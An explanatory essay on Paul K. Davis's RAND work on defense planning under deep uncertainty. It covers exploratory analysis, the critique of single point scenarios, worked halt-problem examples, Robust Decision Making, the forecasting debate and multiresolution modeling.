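# Paul K. Davis on Exploratory Analysis, Deep Uncertainty and Multiresolution Modeling

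## Why Davis objects to planning on a single predicted case

Paul K. Davis is a policy analyst who has spent most of his career at RAND, a nonprofit research organization in California that does much of its work for the US Department of Defense. He earned a doctorate in chemical physics at MIT, then worked on strategic nuclear programs and forces for wars overseas in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he rose to senior executive. At RAND from the early 1980s, he worked on the RAND Strategy Assessment System, an automated wargame, and became a professor in RAND's graduate school. In publications from 1982 to 2023, listed in RAND's *Paul K. Davis — Publications*, he has repeatedly objected that defense planners choose a single picture of the next war, feed it to a large computer model, and treat the result as a guide to what to buy.

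### Models and what can be wrong with them

*The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) adopts a definition of a model as a mathematical or otherwise logically rigorous representation of a system or its behavior. A model may be a computer program or a procedure on paper. Its inputs are the values a user must supply before it produces anything, such as how many divisions the attacker has or how many days of warning the defender gets. A simulation is a model that follows the parts of a system as they interact over time. In a wargame, human players make some or all of the key decisions, often with a simulation working out the consequences. A scenario is the situation under study, meaning who fights whom, where, after what warning and with which allies.

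Two different things can be in doubt when an analyst runs a model. One is the inputs. The other is the structure: whether the model includes every variable that matters, and whether its equations have the right form. Davis (2005), in *Introduction to Multiresolution, Multiperspective Modeling (MRMPM) and Exploratory Analysis*, a tutorial for military analysts, used the Lanchester equations as the example. These date from the First World War and describe how two forces, Red and Blue, wear each other down:

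dR/dt = −Kb · Bᵉ · Rᶠ

dB/dt = −Kr · Bᵍ · Rʰ

R and B are the strengths of the two sides at a given moment, and the left-hand terms are the rates at which those strengths change. The coefficient Kb measures how effectively Blue's units destroy Red's, and Kr measures the reverse. The exponents e, f, g and h determine how losses depend on the size of each force. In the "square law", usually associated with aimed fire, e and h are 1 and f and g are 0, so Red's losses depend only on how many Blue units are shooting. In the "linear law", all four exponents are 1, so losses also rise with the number of targets, as they might when both sides fire blindly into an area.

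A modest error in a coefficient, or the wrong exponents, can change the predicted winner of a battle. In an invented example, Red has 1,500 tanks and Blue has 1,000, each Blue tank is twice as effective as a Red one, and the two sides fight to the finish. Under the square law, a side's power is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which gives Blue 2.0 million and Red 2.25 million. Red wins with 500 tanks left. Under the linear law, power is effectiveness times numbers, so Blue has 2,000 against Red's 1,500 and wins with 250 tanks left. If Blue's advantage is 2.5 instead of 2, Blue also wins under the square law, with about 316 tanks left.

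Davis suggests treating the exponents as inputs too and varying them along with the coefficients, which turns some structural uncertainty into the more manageable kind. He says this works only "to some degree", and no choice of exponents can add a variable that the equations leave out. Combat models have traditionally left out "soft" factors such as leadership and determination because nobody can measure them well. Davis (2010) replied in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* that omitting a factor is itself an assumption, since it amounts to setting the factor to zero, or to one if it is a multiplier. In a close contest, soft factors can have factor-of-two effects, and a factor of two in the right direction would reverse either result in the tank battle above.

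Davis and his colleagues call this sort of uncertainty deep. Davis (2012), in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security*, contrasted it with the normal uncertainty of a poker hand, where the player understands the game and can calculate the odds. Uncertainty is deep when people do not know with confidence the right model, the relevant probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds cases in which experts or stakeholders cannot agree on these things. This addition matters for defense because the army and the air force may each be quite confident in a different model.

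### The case against the point scenario

A point scenario is one fully specified future used as the basis for planning. The Pentagon's point scenario in the 1990s involved two overlapping wars. In Davis's schematic version, Iraq threatens Kuwait, the United States begins to deploy, Iraq mobilizes and invades, and American forces engage. North Korea then prepares to invade, the United States reinforces, and a second war starts, all within about fifty days. Planners fixed the enemies, the warning times, the start dates of each deployment ("C-day") and each invasion ("D-day"), and the units on each side.

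Policymakers called such scenarios illustrative, but Davis recalled in 2010 that their organizations read them as requirements. A force that could handle the case was considered sufficient, and anything the case did not require was considered unnecessary. Analysts then built complicated models and large databases around it. Yet a well-meaning committee had settled on the case, which was neither a meaningful best estimate nor a prudent worse-than-expected case. Picking the worst case would not have solved the problem, because there is no worst case, as Davis (2016) pointed out in *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*. An attack on short warning is bad for the defender, but it gives the attacker less time to mobilize, so the invading force is smaller.

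To show that planning on a single predicted case did harm, Davis cites episodes he saw from inside and outside government. Between 1978 and 1980, many analysts recommended eliminating the army's light divisions because mechanized divisions were more cost-effective in simulated wars in central Europe. Through the 1980s, those who studied the Persian Gulf concentrated on a Soviet invasion, and the United States had only begun turning its attention to Iraq when Saddam Hussein seized Kuwait in 1990. In the late 1990s, planners still assumed they would have substantial warning before a second war with Iraq. Enthusiasts for air power later made the same mistake by emphasizing scenarios in which aircraft could be decisive and playing down those in which the enemy did not cooperate.

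These are recollections chosen because things went wrong, and Davis does not count the point scenarios that served well enough. In the 2016 review, he also allowed that narrow planning may have done less harm during the Cold War, when larger budgets let the services keep some slack and some just-in-case capabilities. The argument is strongest when money is tight, because a force trimmed to fit one case has little left over for another.

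In his 2012 paper, Davis rejects a common defense of planning on a single predicted case, that honest analysts state their assumptions and get the policymaker's agreement before presenting results. He considers this inadequate even when the policymaker finds every assumption reasonable. The analyst should also check that no factor omitted for being uncertain would overturn the conclusion, and should say how to hedge. Davis argues that hedging is more valuable than the last increment of optimizing for the baseline.

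Davis's tutorial treats another obvious remedy, adding scenarios such as a war in the Baltic or over Taiwan, as a common error. Each official scenario still describes only one of the many ways its war could happen. In his illustrative plan for the invasion of Kuwait, the American deployment may begin ten days before the attack, five days before, on the day, or five days after. The enemy may bring 3, 6 or 12 divisions, and local allies may field 0, 3 or 6 brigades. These options alone produce 36 different wars, without varying the weather or the weapons. Davis thinks variation within a named scenario matters, if anything, more for planning than the choice of scenario. He calls running a model across such combinations exploratory analysis.

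Adding more named scenarios also doesn't correct a shared misreading of the enemy. By Davis's account, US intelligence in 1990 was so sure of its picture of Saddam that it discounted an invasion of Kuwait. Davis and a colleague had built alternative models of Saddam's reasoning, and one of them anticipated both the invasion and his later conduct. Because they had built several models, one good fit is weaker evidence than it would be from a single model, and Davis does not rely on it much. He wrote that the purpose was to encourage a well-hedged strategy rather than to get Saddam "right".

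### "The base of sand"

These problems mattered more because the models might be unreliable even with the inputs supplied. People had doubted them for years. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), a 1975 RAND study urged the Pentagon to move talent from building models to empirical work. In 1980 GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, described the scientific understanding of conventional war as relatively primitive. Davis and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, took the complaint further in their 1991 white paper, which grew out of a December 1989 workshop of model builders at RAND. They wrote that the Pentagon was fascinated by faster computers and networked wargames and much too little interested in whether the models were true.

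They give several examples from military modeling. Ground-combat simulations calculated attrition in great detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes buried in the data. Some wargames averaged the terrain over large map hexagons, so officers wrongly concluded that passable country was impenetrable. They also concluded that an attack fails without a big numerical advantage, because the models underestimated surprise and fast maneuver. When NATO asked in 1989 how few divisions could hold its central front, analysts gave figures from 15 to 45 and at first did not mention the disagreement. In November 1990, when the United States was weighing an offensive against Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models in use dealt almost exclusively with American defense.

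Davis and Blumenthal noted in the paper that, historically, the raw ratio of forces has had no relationship to who won. Models can make sense of the record only after adjusting for terrain, preparation and fighting quality, and some of those values may not be known before a battle. A model can therefore explain past battles well and still predict the next one poorly.

They proposed an Office of Military Science that would sponsor historical research, model comparisons and open publication, but would not have the power to certify models centrally. The paper is a polemic by insiders, who admitted making only a minimal effort to organize their examples and deliberately left out the field's successes. The dispute was still going in December 2018, when the journal *Phalanx* published an article by Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer. According to The Dupuy Institute, the article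 was partly a rebuttal of the institute's own post on the base-of-sand problem.

### The 2016 review of Pentagon analysis

In 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld introduced capabilities-based planning, which was meant to prepare forces for a range of conflicts, but much of the analysis stayed the same. Ten years later the director of the Pentagon's cost and program evaluation office disbanded its campaign-modeling group, a sizable team that simulated whole wars, and stopped producing the detailed "analytic baselines" that the services used. Congress asked for an independent assessment, which Davis carried out using more than 30 interviews.

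Officials who considered the closure well justified told Davis that a baseline could take 18 months to build and that results depended heavily on assumptions that were too numerous and too deeply buried to follow. Briefers sometimes answered a hard question with "Well, that is what the model said." Critics of the closure thought the Pentagon had discarded what was useful along with what was flawed, leaving the 2014 defense review without analytic grounding and the services without the common data that had made their studies comparable.

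Davis found that his research supported both the criticisms of the old process and the need to recreate, in a different form, what had been lost. On a subjective scale from 1 to 9, he gave the process a 3 for its support of high-level analysis in 2011 and a 2 for what remained in 2016. Its score for expertise fell from 5 to 4. He thought the root problem was the level of detail. Policy staff wrote scenarios full of dilemmas, and the process then narrowed each one to a single path. Analysts were supposed to explore variations, but they rarely did because every variation needed new operational concepts and new data. Davis warned that restoring the old system would recreate something already known to be inadequate.

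Removing the baselines does not appear to have made room for broader analysis. In 2019 GAO found that the department still had no body or process for comparing force structures across the services, and that earlier reforms had failed. Karlin, a former official, told Inside Defense that the three offices in charge had stopped working together, and said, "Right now, everybody wins." Even a poor shared case lets a secretary compare rival claims on the same terms.

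### The argument from forecasting

The best argument against Davis rests on that need for a common answer. A defense secretary signs one budget, and a force that hedges against everything is unaffordable. Somebody must decide which dangers deserve money, and that decision implies a judgment of likelihood even if nobody writes it down. It is therefore better to write the judgment down and check it. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) recall in *Geopolitical Forecasting How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* that Henry Kissinger asked for this in 1973. He saw policymaking as making complicated bets and wanted "estimates of the relevant betting odds".

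Forecasting tournaments provide evidence that people can supply such odds. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes a four-year tournament, begun in 2011 by the US intelligence community's research agency, that drew over a million forecasts on 500 questions, such as whether Tunisia's president would flee into exile within six months. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. The State Department later used the project's tournaments in deciding how much to invest in manual eradication technologies in Colombia, according to a case study from CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024) reports that individual forecasters also beat chance on border changes and secessions 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

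Planners may be able to predict better than chance whether a border will move and still not know how much warning an attack will give or which allies will open their airfields. Poast argues in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that the easy predictions are about tomorrow's routine events or about geological timescales. Forces bought today have to serve between those extremes, where prediction is harder.

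Davis joined the dispute in 2021 as third author of *Forecasts and decisions*, a commentary arguing that where uncertainty makes forecasting hard, the measure of merit should be "better decisions, not better predictions" (Popper, Lempert and colleagues, 2021). An analyst can ask under which conditions a plan fails, and whether a cheap change would prevent it, without first agreeing on how likely those conditions are. Success is hard to score under this approach, because a forecaster's record can be checked against events, whereas a hedge against a war that never happens looks like waste even if it was wise.

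The paper they were answering was Lustick and Tetlock's *The simulation manifesto* (2021), which argued that data and area expertise alone cannot anticipate rare, high-impact events such as sneak attacks and pandemics. Instead of a single prediction, Lustick and Tetlock called for computer simulations, guided by social-science theory, that replay history many times and produce calibrated forecasts of how likely an outcome is if the government takes a given action. Their example is a simulation of Bangladesh's politics that was used to support US policymaking in the summer of 2013, and the University of Pennsylvania hosts its files.

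The two sides agree on a good deal. Popper and his co-authors called the case for theory-guided simulation persuasive and expected each camp to gain from the other's methods. Tetlock told a Harvard Kennedy School audience that "we often have very limited predictive ability" and too much confidence in explanations made up afterwards. The two sides disagree about probabilities. Lustick and Tetlock want to calibrate and use them. Robert Lempert, one of Davis's co-authors, argued again in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty.

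The disagreement looks narrower when the question of which conflicts deserve attention first is separated from the question of how a war would unfold. Odds from forecasters with a track record can help with the first, but they help much less with the details of a war nobody has fought. Some RAND researchers are now working on combining forecasting with scenario planning, and *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to scenario planning rather than a replacement.

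## How to explore many assumptions and choose a hedged strategy

To see how much a result depends on their assumptions, analysts usually run a sensitivity analysis. They start from a best-estimate case and change one input at a time, noting how much the result changes. Exploratory analysis drops the best-estimate case and varies the inputs together, because a plan can succeed when any one input is unfavorable and still fail when two are.

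### From one named war to 2,304 cases

The analyst first lists wars that are "not-implausible", picks one, and asks what could vary within it. The answers become the dimensions of the scenario space. Davis's plan for studying the invasion of Kuwait has six dimensions, and the 36 versions of the war mentioned earlier vary only two of them, the setting and the forces.

| Dimension | Values tried | Combinations |
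|---|---|---|
| Political-military setting | US deployment begins 10 days before the invasion, 5 days before, on the day, or 5 days after | 4 |
| Strategies | Enemy attacks on 1 or 3 axes, with separations of 50 or 100 meters | 4 |
| Forces | 3, 6 or 12 enemy divisions; 0, 3 or 6 allied brigades | 9 |
| Weapons | Enemy has advanced air defenses or not; US has advanced long-range fires or not | 4 |
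| Environment | Open or mixed terrain, under heavy cloud | 2 |
| Algorithms | Air and missile attack slows the advance a little or a lot | 2 |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 2,304 cases, which Davis rounds to "about 2500". The algorithms row covers doubt about the model itself. Nobody knows how much an attack delays a column of vehicles beyond destroying some of them, so the analyst runs the model both ways.

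Davis suggests using a fault tree to decide which variables to include in the plan. The analyst writes the failure at the top, then its possible causes, then the possible causes of each of those. In a tree from about 1996, the defense of the Gulf fails because US forces arrive too late, air forces are ineffective, or the Gulf states' own forces collapse quickly. Lower-level causes include air defenses that take a long time to suppress and a shortage of anti-armor munitions. Chemical weapons could close air bases and contaminate equipment stored in the region, so late arrival and weak air power are worth varying together. Davis lists correctives alongside the tree, including more forward-deployed forces and frequent exercises with the Gulf states. A fault tree can only contain failures that somebody has thought of, so it is best drawn up by people who disagree.

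The analyst then chooses a range for each variable, runs the combinations, and looks for what the failures have in common. *Exploratory Analysis*, Davis's 1997 appendix on military modeling, describes using computer graphics to "fly through the outcome space" in search of bad regions. Some hedges are obvious from the start, such as storing equipment near the likely battlefield. Exploration reveals others, such as buying several kinds of precision weapon so that no single countermeasure defeats them all. The analyst adds the hedges, runs the cases again, and reports the circumstances in which each version of the strategy works.

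One chart in the tutorial plots the day deployment begins against the size and skill of the threat. A boundary separates likely success from likely failure. A second version shows how much of the failure region a rapid insertion force could turn into likely success in good circumstances.

### The halt problem, worked through

Davis applied the method most fully to the halt problem, the problem of whether a defender's air and missile forces can stop an invading armored army and how far the army gets first. In *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"*, Davis and Carrillo (1997) ran many tens of thousands of cases through a simple spreadsheet model. A much smaller invented example shows why the combinations matter.

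Suppose the invader stops after losing 1,000 vehicles, and its objective is 600 km away. The defender has S shooters (aircraft or missile launchers) at the start and adds a more each day. Each shooter kills k vehicles a day, and the army advances v km a day. After t days the defender has had S·t + a·t²/2 shooter-days, so the halt comes when

k(S·t + a·t²/2) = 1,000

Solving for t and multiplying by the speed gives the halt distance:

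D = v · [−S + √(S² + 2,000a/k)] / a

In the base case, S is 100, a is 20, k is 1 and v is 50. The enemy halts after 6.18 days, at about 309 km. Three things could go wrong: the defender has no shooters in place at the start, each shooter kills only 0.5 vehicles a day, or the enemy advances 70 km a day. The table gives the halt distance in kilometers for all eight combinations, first without a hedge and then with each of three hedges.

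| What goes wrong | No hedge | 100 shooters always in place | 40 shooters added a day | Advance slowed by 20 km a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 309 | 309 | 250 | 185 |
| No initial shooters | 500 | 309 | 354 | 300 |
| Half the kills | 500 | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| Fast advance | 433 | 433 | 350 | 309 |
| No initial shooters, half the kills | 707 (fails) | 500 | 500 | 424 |
| No initial shooters, fast advance | 700 (fails) | 433 | 495 | 500 |
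| Half the kills, fast advance | 700 (fails) | 700 (fails) | 547 | 500 |
| All three | 990 (fails) | 700 (fails) | 700 (fails) | 707 (fails) |

The plan fails in four of the eight combinations. An analyst who changed one input at a time would see only the first four rows, where the plan succeeds with at least 100 km to spare, and would call it sound. Keeping 100 shooters in place cuts the failures from four to two. Doubling the reinforcement rate, or slowing the enemy by 20 km a day, cuts them to one. Any two of these hedges together eliminate the failures, so a planner could choose the cheapest pair.

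RAND's larger studies suggest similar hedges. Davis, Bigelow and McEver (1999), in *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"*, concluded that an early halt in Kuwait was very difficult but feasible in some circumstances, and that slowing the advance was critical. They recommended helping local allies delay the enemy, having in-place forces that react aggressively to warning, and making long-range weapons effective before the enemy's air defenses are fully suppressed. They also suggested attacking the front of the column, which would slow the whole invasion but crowd many aircraft and missiles into the same area.

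They warned against exploring only what could go wrong, as the invented example does. The enemy may also fight worse than expected. If the invader gives up after losing 500 vehicles, then even without a hedge, the defender fails only when all three things go wrong. An analysis that leaves out enemy weaknesses will underrate what a defender can do. Davis and his colleagues also thought models and wargames could not settle everything, and wanted field experiments on questions such as how quickly a new headquarters could learn to direct so many weapons at moving targets.

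### Keeping the number of runs manageable

The number of cases grows very quickly with the number of uncertain inputs. M inputs with N values each give N to the power M combinations, so eight inputs with five values each require 390,625 runs. These would take about four and a half days at one second per run, or about 45 years at one hour per run. Adding a ninth input with five values would multiply either time by five.

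One remedy is to run a well-chosen sample of the combinations. In a fractional factorial design, the analyst runs a balanced fraction of them, sees which variables seem important, and designs the next batch around those variables. In a Latin hypercube design, the analyst divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and samples each slice once, so 500 runs cover 500 different values of every input. Davis recommends both designs in his 1997 appendix but notes that industrial applications usually involve fewer uncertain variables than military problems do.

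Sampling can mislead, as the halt table shows. One standard half-fraction of its eight cases contains the three single misfortunes and the case with all three, and only one of those four fails. The other half-fraction contains the base case and the three pairs, and three of those four fail. Both designs are balanced, but an analyst who ran only the first would estimate that a quarter of the cases fail, when half do.

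To explore many assumptions, Davis prefers a fast, understandable model with few inputs, perhaps 5 to 10 instead of 100. RAND built *EXHALT*, a relatively simple personal-computer model of the halt problem, for this kind of exploration. A small model also makes the results easier to interpret, which faster computers do not. *Seeing the forest for the scenarios*, a paper on energy planning, cites one study that found 441 feasible ways for Europe to become carbon neutral and another that generated 1,968 designs for a renewable European electricity system. Decision-makers struggle with sets that large, and the paper uses decision trees to sort them.

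### Ranges or probabilities

In the parametric exploration described so far, the analyst sets each input to particular values and records the result of each combination. In probabilistic exploration, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws thousands of random combinations, and reports how often each outcome occurs. This method handles many more variables and gives little weight to unlikely combinations. It can also reveal a danger that an average would hide. In one of Davis's displays, the likely halt distances run from around 150 km to beyond 600 km, with a tail of bad outcomes at the longest distances.

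Davis still prefers to begin with parametric exploration, and he wrote that "probabilistic allure can be insidious, especially in war." A probability distribution obscures which causes led to which effects and mixes cases that a strategist would want to keep apart. Its inputs are also often correlated in ways the analyst has ignored.

The halt example shows how much correlation can matter. If each of the three misfortunes has a one-in-five chance and they are independent, at least two occur 10.4 percent of the time, which is the chance of failure. Hedging by doubling the reinforcement rate cuts that chance to 0.8 percent. But a capable enemy would try to attack without warning, move fast and disrupt the defender's aircraft all at once. If the misfortunes always occur together, each still has a one-in-five chance, but the chance of failure is 20 percent with or without the extra reinforcements.

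Davis also allows a hybrid, in which the analyst varies the critical factors parametrically and treats the rest as random. He considers its results harder to interpret and still potentially misleading.

### FAR strategies and the analyst's duty

Davis wants analysts to look for strategies that are flexible, adaptive and robust (FAR). In *A New Ethical Principle for Analysts Who Use Models* (2021), he defines flexibility as the ability to cope with a change of mission, adaptiveness as the ability to cope with a change of circumstances, and robustness as the ability to withstand adverse shocks. Robustness also covers the possibility that a rival view of the problem is closer to the truth. In the halt problem, aircraft that could fight in another theater would add flexibility. Crews able to switch targets when the column hides under camouflage would add adaptiveness, and spreading the aircraft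 over several bases would add robustness against an attack on one of them.

In the same paper, Davis proposes making the search for such strategies a professional obligation. He had already called it inadequate merely to state assumptions. In practice, he writes, analysts present a long list in fine print, busy officials see it as "tail-covering", and reviewers delete it or move it to an appendix. Under the new principle, analysts would routinely show clients how results change when major assumptions vary together, and then how to hedge. Model builders would have a duty to make this possible. The first chart in a briefing would compare options by the range of circumstances in which each turns out well, instead of showing a base case as it usually does today.

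Davis acknowledges that policy analysts have no code of ethics into which this could be written. In *Confronting Model Uncertainty in Policy Analysis for Complex Systems* (2019), he and his RAND colleague Steven Popper had argued that methods for dealing with uncertainty about the model itself already exist, and that progress depends on policymakers, as the customers for analysis, demanding them. Their abstract suggests that analysis which ignores uncertainty about models and inputs "may come to be regarded as fatally flawed", which Davis strengthened to "will be" in his 2021 paper.

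It is odd to treat a choice of method as a matter of ethics, and an analyst with a month and a small budget may be unable to comply with the principle. The part that is hardest to dispute is that an analyst who knows a plausible combination of assumptions would make the recommended plan fail, and leaves it out of the briefing, has misled the client, even if an appendix lists every assumption.

### Robust Decision Making

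Robert Lempert, Popper and Steven Bankes developed a closely related method, Robust Decision Making, at RAND, mostly for civilian problems such as climate and water. It grew out of the same debates about what to do with combat models that nobody could validate. The people involved in a decision first agree on goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run each option through a large set of possible futures and use a search algorithm to look for short descriptions of the futures in which an option misses its goals, a step called scenario discovery. The group weighs the tradeoffs, revises the options and repeats the process. Revised options often include signposts, developments that would trigger a change of course.

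In an early application from 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether a carbon tax should be combined with subsidies for new technology. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, and they used it to generate 1,611 futures consistent with past economic data. The combination generally did better than the tax alone, except where climate damage was low or new technology faced few barriers to spreading. A computer search found no counterexamples to this pattern.

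They compared policies by regret, the gap between how an option does in a given future and how the best available option would have done. Regret can distinguish between hedges that succeed in the same number of cases. In the halt table, faster reinforcement and a slower enemy each succeed in seven cases out of eight. Faster reinforcement is at most about 90 km worse than the best of the three hedges in any row, while slowing the enemy is at most about 67 km worse. If the two cost the same, a planner who wants to limit regret would slow the enemy.

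Davis now describes the search for FAR strategies as part of Robust Decision Making, with differences mainly in emphasis. He relies more on small causal models that an official can question in a meeting, while Lempert's school relies more on search algorithms and on discussion among people with conflicting interests. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method as multiscenario, multiobjective analysis, which means comparing options across many futures and against several goals at once. In *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, researchers outside RAND used the method to test different harvest rates and fixed catch levels in a linked biological and economic model. They varied the emissions scenario and tried more than one type of equation for how a fish stock replenishes itself. Trying different equations addresses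 the kind of doubt about models that Davis and Popper want analysts to address. Running large realistic models thousands of times still takes a lot of computing, which limits the method's use.

### Guessed ranges, paralysis and cost

The ranges are guesses too. If the invented example had used 0.7 kills a day as its low value instead of 0.5, only two of the eight combinations would fail, and one of the others would succeed by 2 km. The number of failing cases depends on the ranges the analyst chooses, so it is not a probability. Davis lists poor knowledge of ranges among the barriers to exploratory analysis. The best response is to report the values at which failure begins. With 100 shooters in place and an advance of 50 km a day, the defense fails if the kill rate drops below about 0.38. At 70 km a day, it fails below about 0.63. These thresholds don't depend on the chosen ranges, and an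 official can ask a pilot whether 0.63 is realistic. They do depend on the model, and deciding which values are too implausible to worry about still requires a judgment of likelihood.

Many officials have the more practical worry that talking about uncertainty leads to indecision while the problem gets worse. Davis concedes that this was perhaps justified in the past, when uncertainty analysis did little to help people decide. He argues that the newer methods produce a recommended action with hedges and take no more time than ordinary due diligence. If middle managers still resist, he advises analysts to cite the defense secretaries who have asked for this kind of analysis, though doing so will not get anyone to act on the chart, even if it may get the chart into the briefing.

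Hedges also cost money. Davis compares them to home insurance, where the owner can accept a large deductible to lower the premium, or leave out flood cover if it is too expensive. He wants analysts to offer several levels of hedging and let the client decide how much to buy. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because insurers have records of how often houses burn down and nobody has such records for a particular war. In the halt example, analysts can use exploration to find the cheapest pair of hedges that covers every case, but not to decide whether the second hedge is worth buying when the money could be spent preparing for a different war. The forecasters' odds would help with that decision.

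### Experiments on whether it helps

There is little experimental evidence, even for scenario planning, the older and more widely used practice of preparing for a few contrasting futures. Phadnis (2017) reviewed the literature on how scenario planning affects managers' judgment and found only three experiments, all with students. Two produced conflicting findings about its effect on confidence. In the third, participants showed less framing bias and rated their own decisions as better.

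*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the closest thing to a controlled test of the methods described here. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those given scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Calling this an improvement assumes a preference for robust strategies, since a good forecast might have justified a riskier one.

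Greater attention to the worst case can also be expensive. Budescu, Broomell and colleagues (2014), in *Aided and unaided decisions with imprecise probabilities in the domain of losses*, had people choose between gambles on an urn whose contents they only partly knew. The participants preferred safe options even at a high premium, and more strongly as the range of possible probabilities widened. Two decision aids reduced this tendency. One calculated expected values from the participant's own probabilities, and the other graphed results over the whole range. An official shown only a wide range may therefore buy too much insurance, which supports Davis's advice to show the price and effect of each hedge.

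Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied scenario discovery through two experiments and interviews with experts. The experts found traditionally written scenarios easier to understand, but thought the computer-derived ones were more useful for weighing tradeoffs and making choices. These findings are opinions and don't show whether anyone made better decisions.

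No published experiment appears to have given some planners exploratory analysis and others ordinary sensitivity analysis, then compared the results of their decisions. Wars are too rare for this comparison, but researchers could use a simulated conflict whose rules the planners don't know.

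## How to build models that work at several levels of detail

Davis's small models for exploratory analysis depend on numbers nobody can observe directly. In the halt example, each shooter kills one vehicle a day. That figure combines how often an aircraft flies, what it carries, how well its crew finds targets and many other factors. Davis connects such numbers to the underlying details through multiresolution modeling, which is building one model, or a linked family of models, that describes the same phenomena at several levels of detail.

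Resolution is the level of detail at which a model represents things, their attributes and processes. A model can be detailed in one respect and coarse in another. For example, Davis and Zeigler's *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models* describes a simulation that tracks every vehicle but moves them all in lockstep. It also calculates losses for a whole battalion, then divides them among its vehicles.

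A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate, because the analyst may not have the information it requires. An analyst can estimate the price of a new weapon by adding up the costs of hundreds of components, but if each cost is an educated guess, the total is often wrong and usually too low. Davis and Bigelow (1998) note in *Experiments in Multiresolution Modeling (MRM)* that multiplying the weapon's expected weight by a historical cost per pound often gives a better estimate.

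### Why Davis wants simple and detailed models together

People reason at several levels of detail. In one of Davis and Bigelow's illustrations, a commander asks what happens if the allies on the left flank fight only half as well as hoped. The analyst's detailed model has no input for this, only 14 that are probably related, such as artillery's rate of fire, and varying any one of them might not answer the question. In another, a simple model indicates that a better air-to-air missile would let the force manage with a fifth as many aircraft. A senior officer suspects that quality does not replace numbers so neatly when many aircraft fight at once, and checking this requires a detailed model.

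Knowledge also comes at several levels of detail. Engineers measure the friction between a tire and a road rather than deriving it from quantum mechanics. Military analysts know from experience roughly how long orders take to reach units, even though no detailed model explains every delay.

Detailed combat models often contain little about decisions. Analysts write scripts that fix in advance when units arrive, where they move and how long they fight, and revise them until the baseline run looks credible. They may then change the weapons or the enemy's numbers without changing the scripts, which Davis and Bigelow call "dubious practice". The scripted units keep fighting even when they are losing so badly that a real commander would withdraw. A simple model with a rule for withdrawal may therefore describe the battle better than one that tracks every tank but follows a script.

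Bigelow had met a similar problem in Air Force logistics. He used a detailed model of repairable aircraft parts to estimate the budget for buying them. The model was adequate for perhaps 99 percent of the parts, and managers handled the exceptions by hand. The budget estimate was still completely wrong, because managers usually dealt with an exceptional part by buying more of it. Only a few parts were exceptional at any moment, but many became so during the two or three years between setting the budget and receiving the parts.

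Davis and Bigelow also cite a traffic study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers first simulated Albuquerque's traffic in great detail on very powerful computers and got "miserable" results. They started again with a few rules, such as speeding up when the car ahead draws away, and could easily calibrate the resulting patterns to real traffic. The second model still followed individual cars, so the episode supports leaving out irrelevant detail more than working with averages. The account comes from conversations with two of the researchers.

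Detailed models also take more labor to build, debug and supply with inputs, and Davis and Bigelow noted in 1998 that faster computers did little to reduce that labor. AI can now do some of it, but answering the commander's question about the left flank would still require a model with an input for how well allies fight.

### A tree of variables

Davis prefers to arrange a model's variables as a tree, with the broadest variable at the top and the more detailed variables that determine it on the branches below. Davis and Zeigler illustrate this with a ship under missile attack. The top variable is the probability that the ship survives. The next level contains the number of attacking missiles, the fraction that leak through the defenses, and the chance that a hit disables the ship. The fraction that leak through depends on the radar, the incoming missiles and the interceptors.

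A user can enter the tree at any level. Someone running a wargame may set the ship's chance of survival directly and vary it. Someone studying defenses may set the leakage rate, and an engineer may calculate that rate from the radar's performance. Suppose ten missiles attack, each has a one-in-ten chance of leaking through, and each one that does has an even chance of disabling the ship. If the missiles act independently, the ship survives with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent.

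Averaging a number before moving it up the tree can discard information that changes the answer. Suppose the 10 percent leakage rate is an average, because the defense stops everything on half of all days and lets through 20 percent on the other half, when the enemy jams the radar. The ship then survives every attack on days without jamming and about 35 percent of attacks on jamming days, for an average of 67 percent instead of 60. Davis and his co-authors therefore want some of the higher variables to be probability distributions.

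Real systems rarely form a perfect tree. If a large salvo overwhelms the interceptors, for example, the leakage rate depends on the number of missiles, so two branches of the tree interact. Davis and Bigelow look for variables that keep such links weak, then either ignore the links or add a small correction. They call the result nearly hierarchical. In their version of the halt problem with six types of aircraft and missiles, this approach could cut the inputs from 48 to between five and eight.

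### Exact, approximate and fitted simplifications

Some simplifications don't change a model's results at all. For example, the number of vehicles killed in a day is the number of aircraft times sorties per aircraft per day times kills per sortie. A hundred aircraft kill 100 vehicles a day whether each flies two sorties with half a kill per sortie or one sortie with one kill. If the model uses these three variables only as a product, the analyst can replace them with a single variable, kills per day.

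Kills per day is no longer enough if the model also counts aircraft losses. If the enemy shoots down one aircraft per hundred sorties, the force loses two of every hundred aircraft a day when each flies twice, and one when each flies once. An aggregation can be exact in one version of a model and wrong in the next, which is why programmers who expect to add features often avoid such aggregations.

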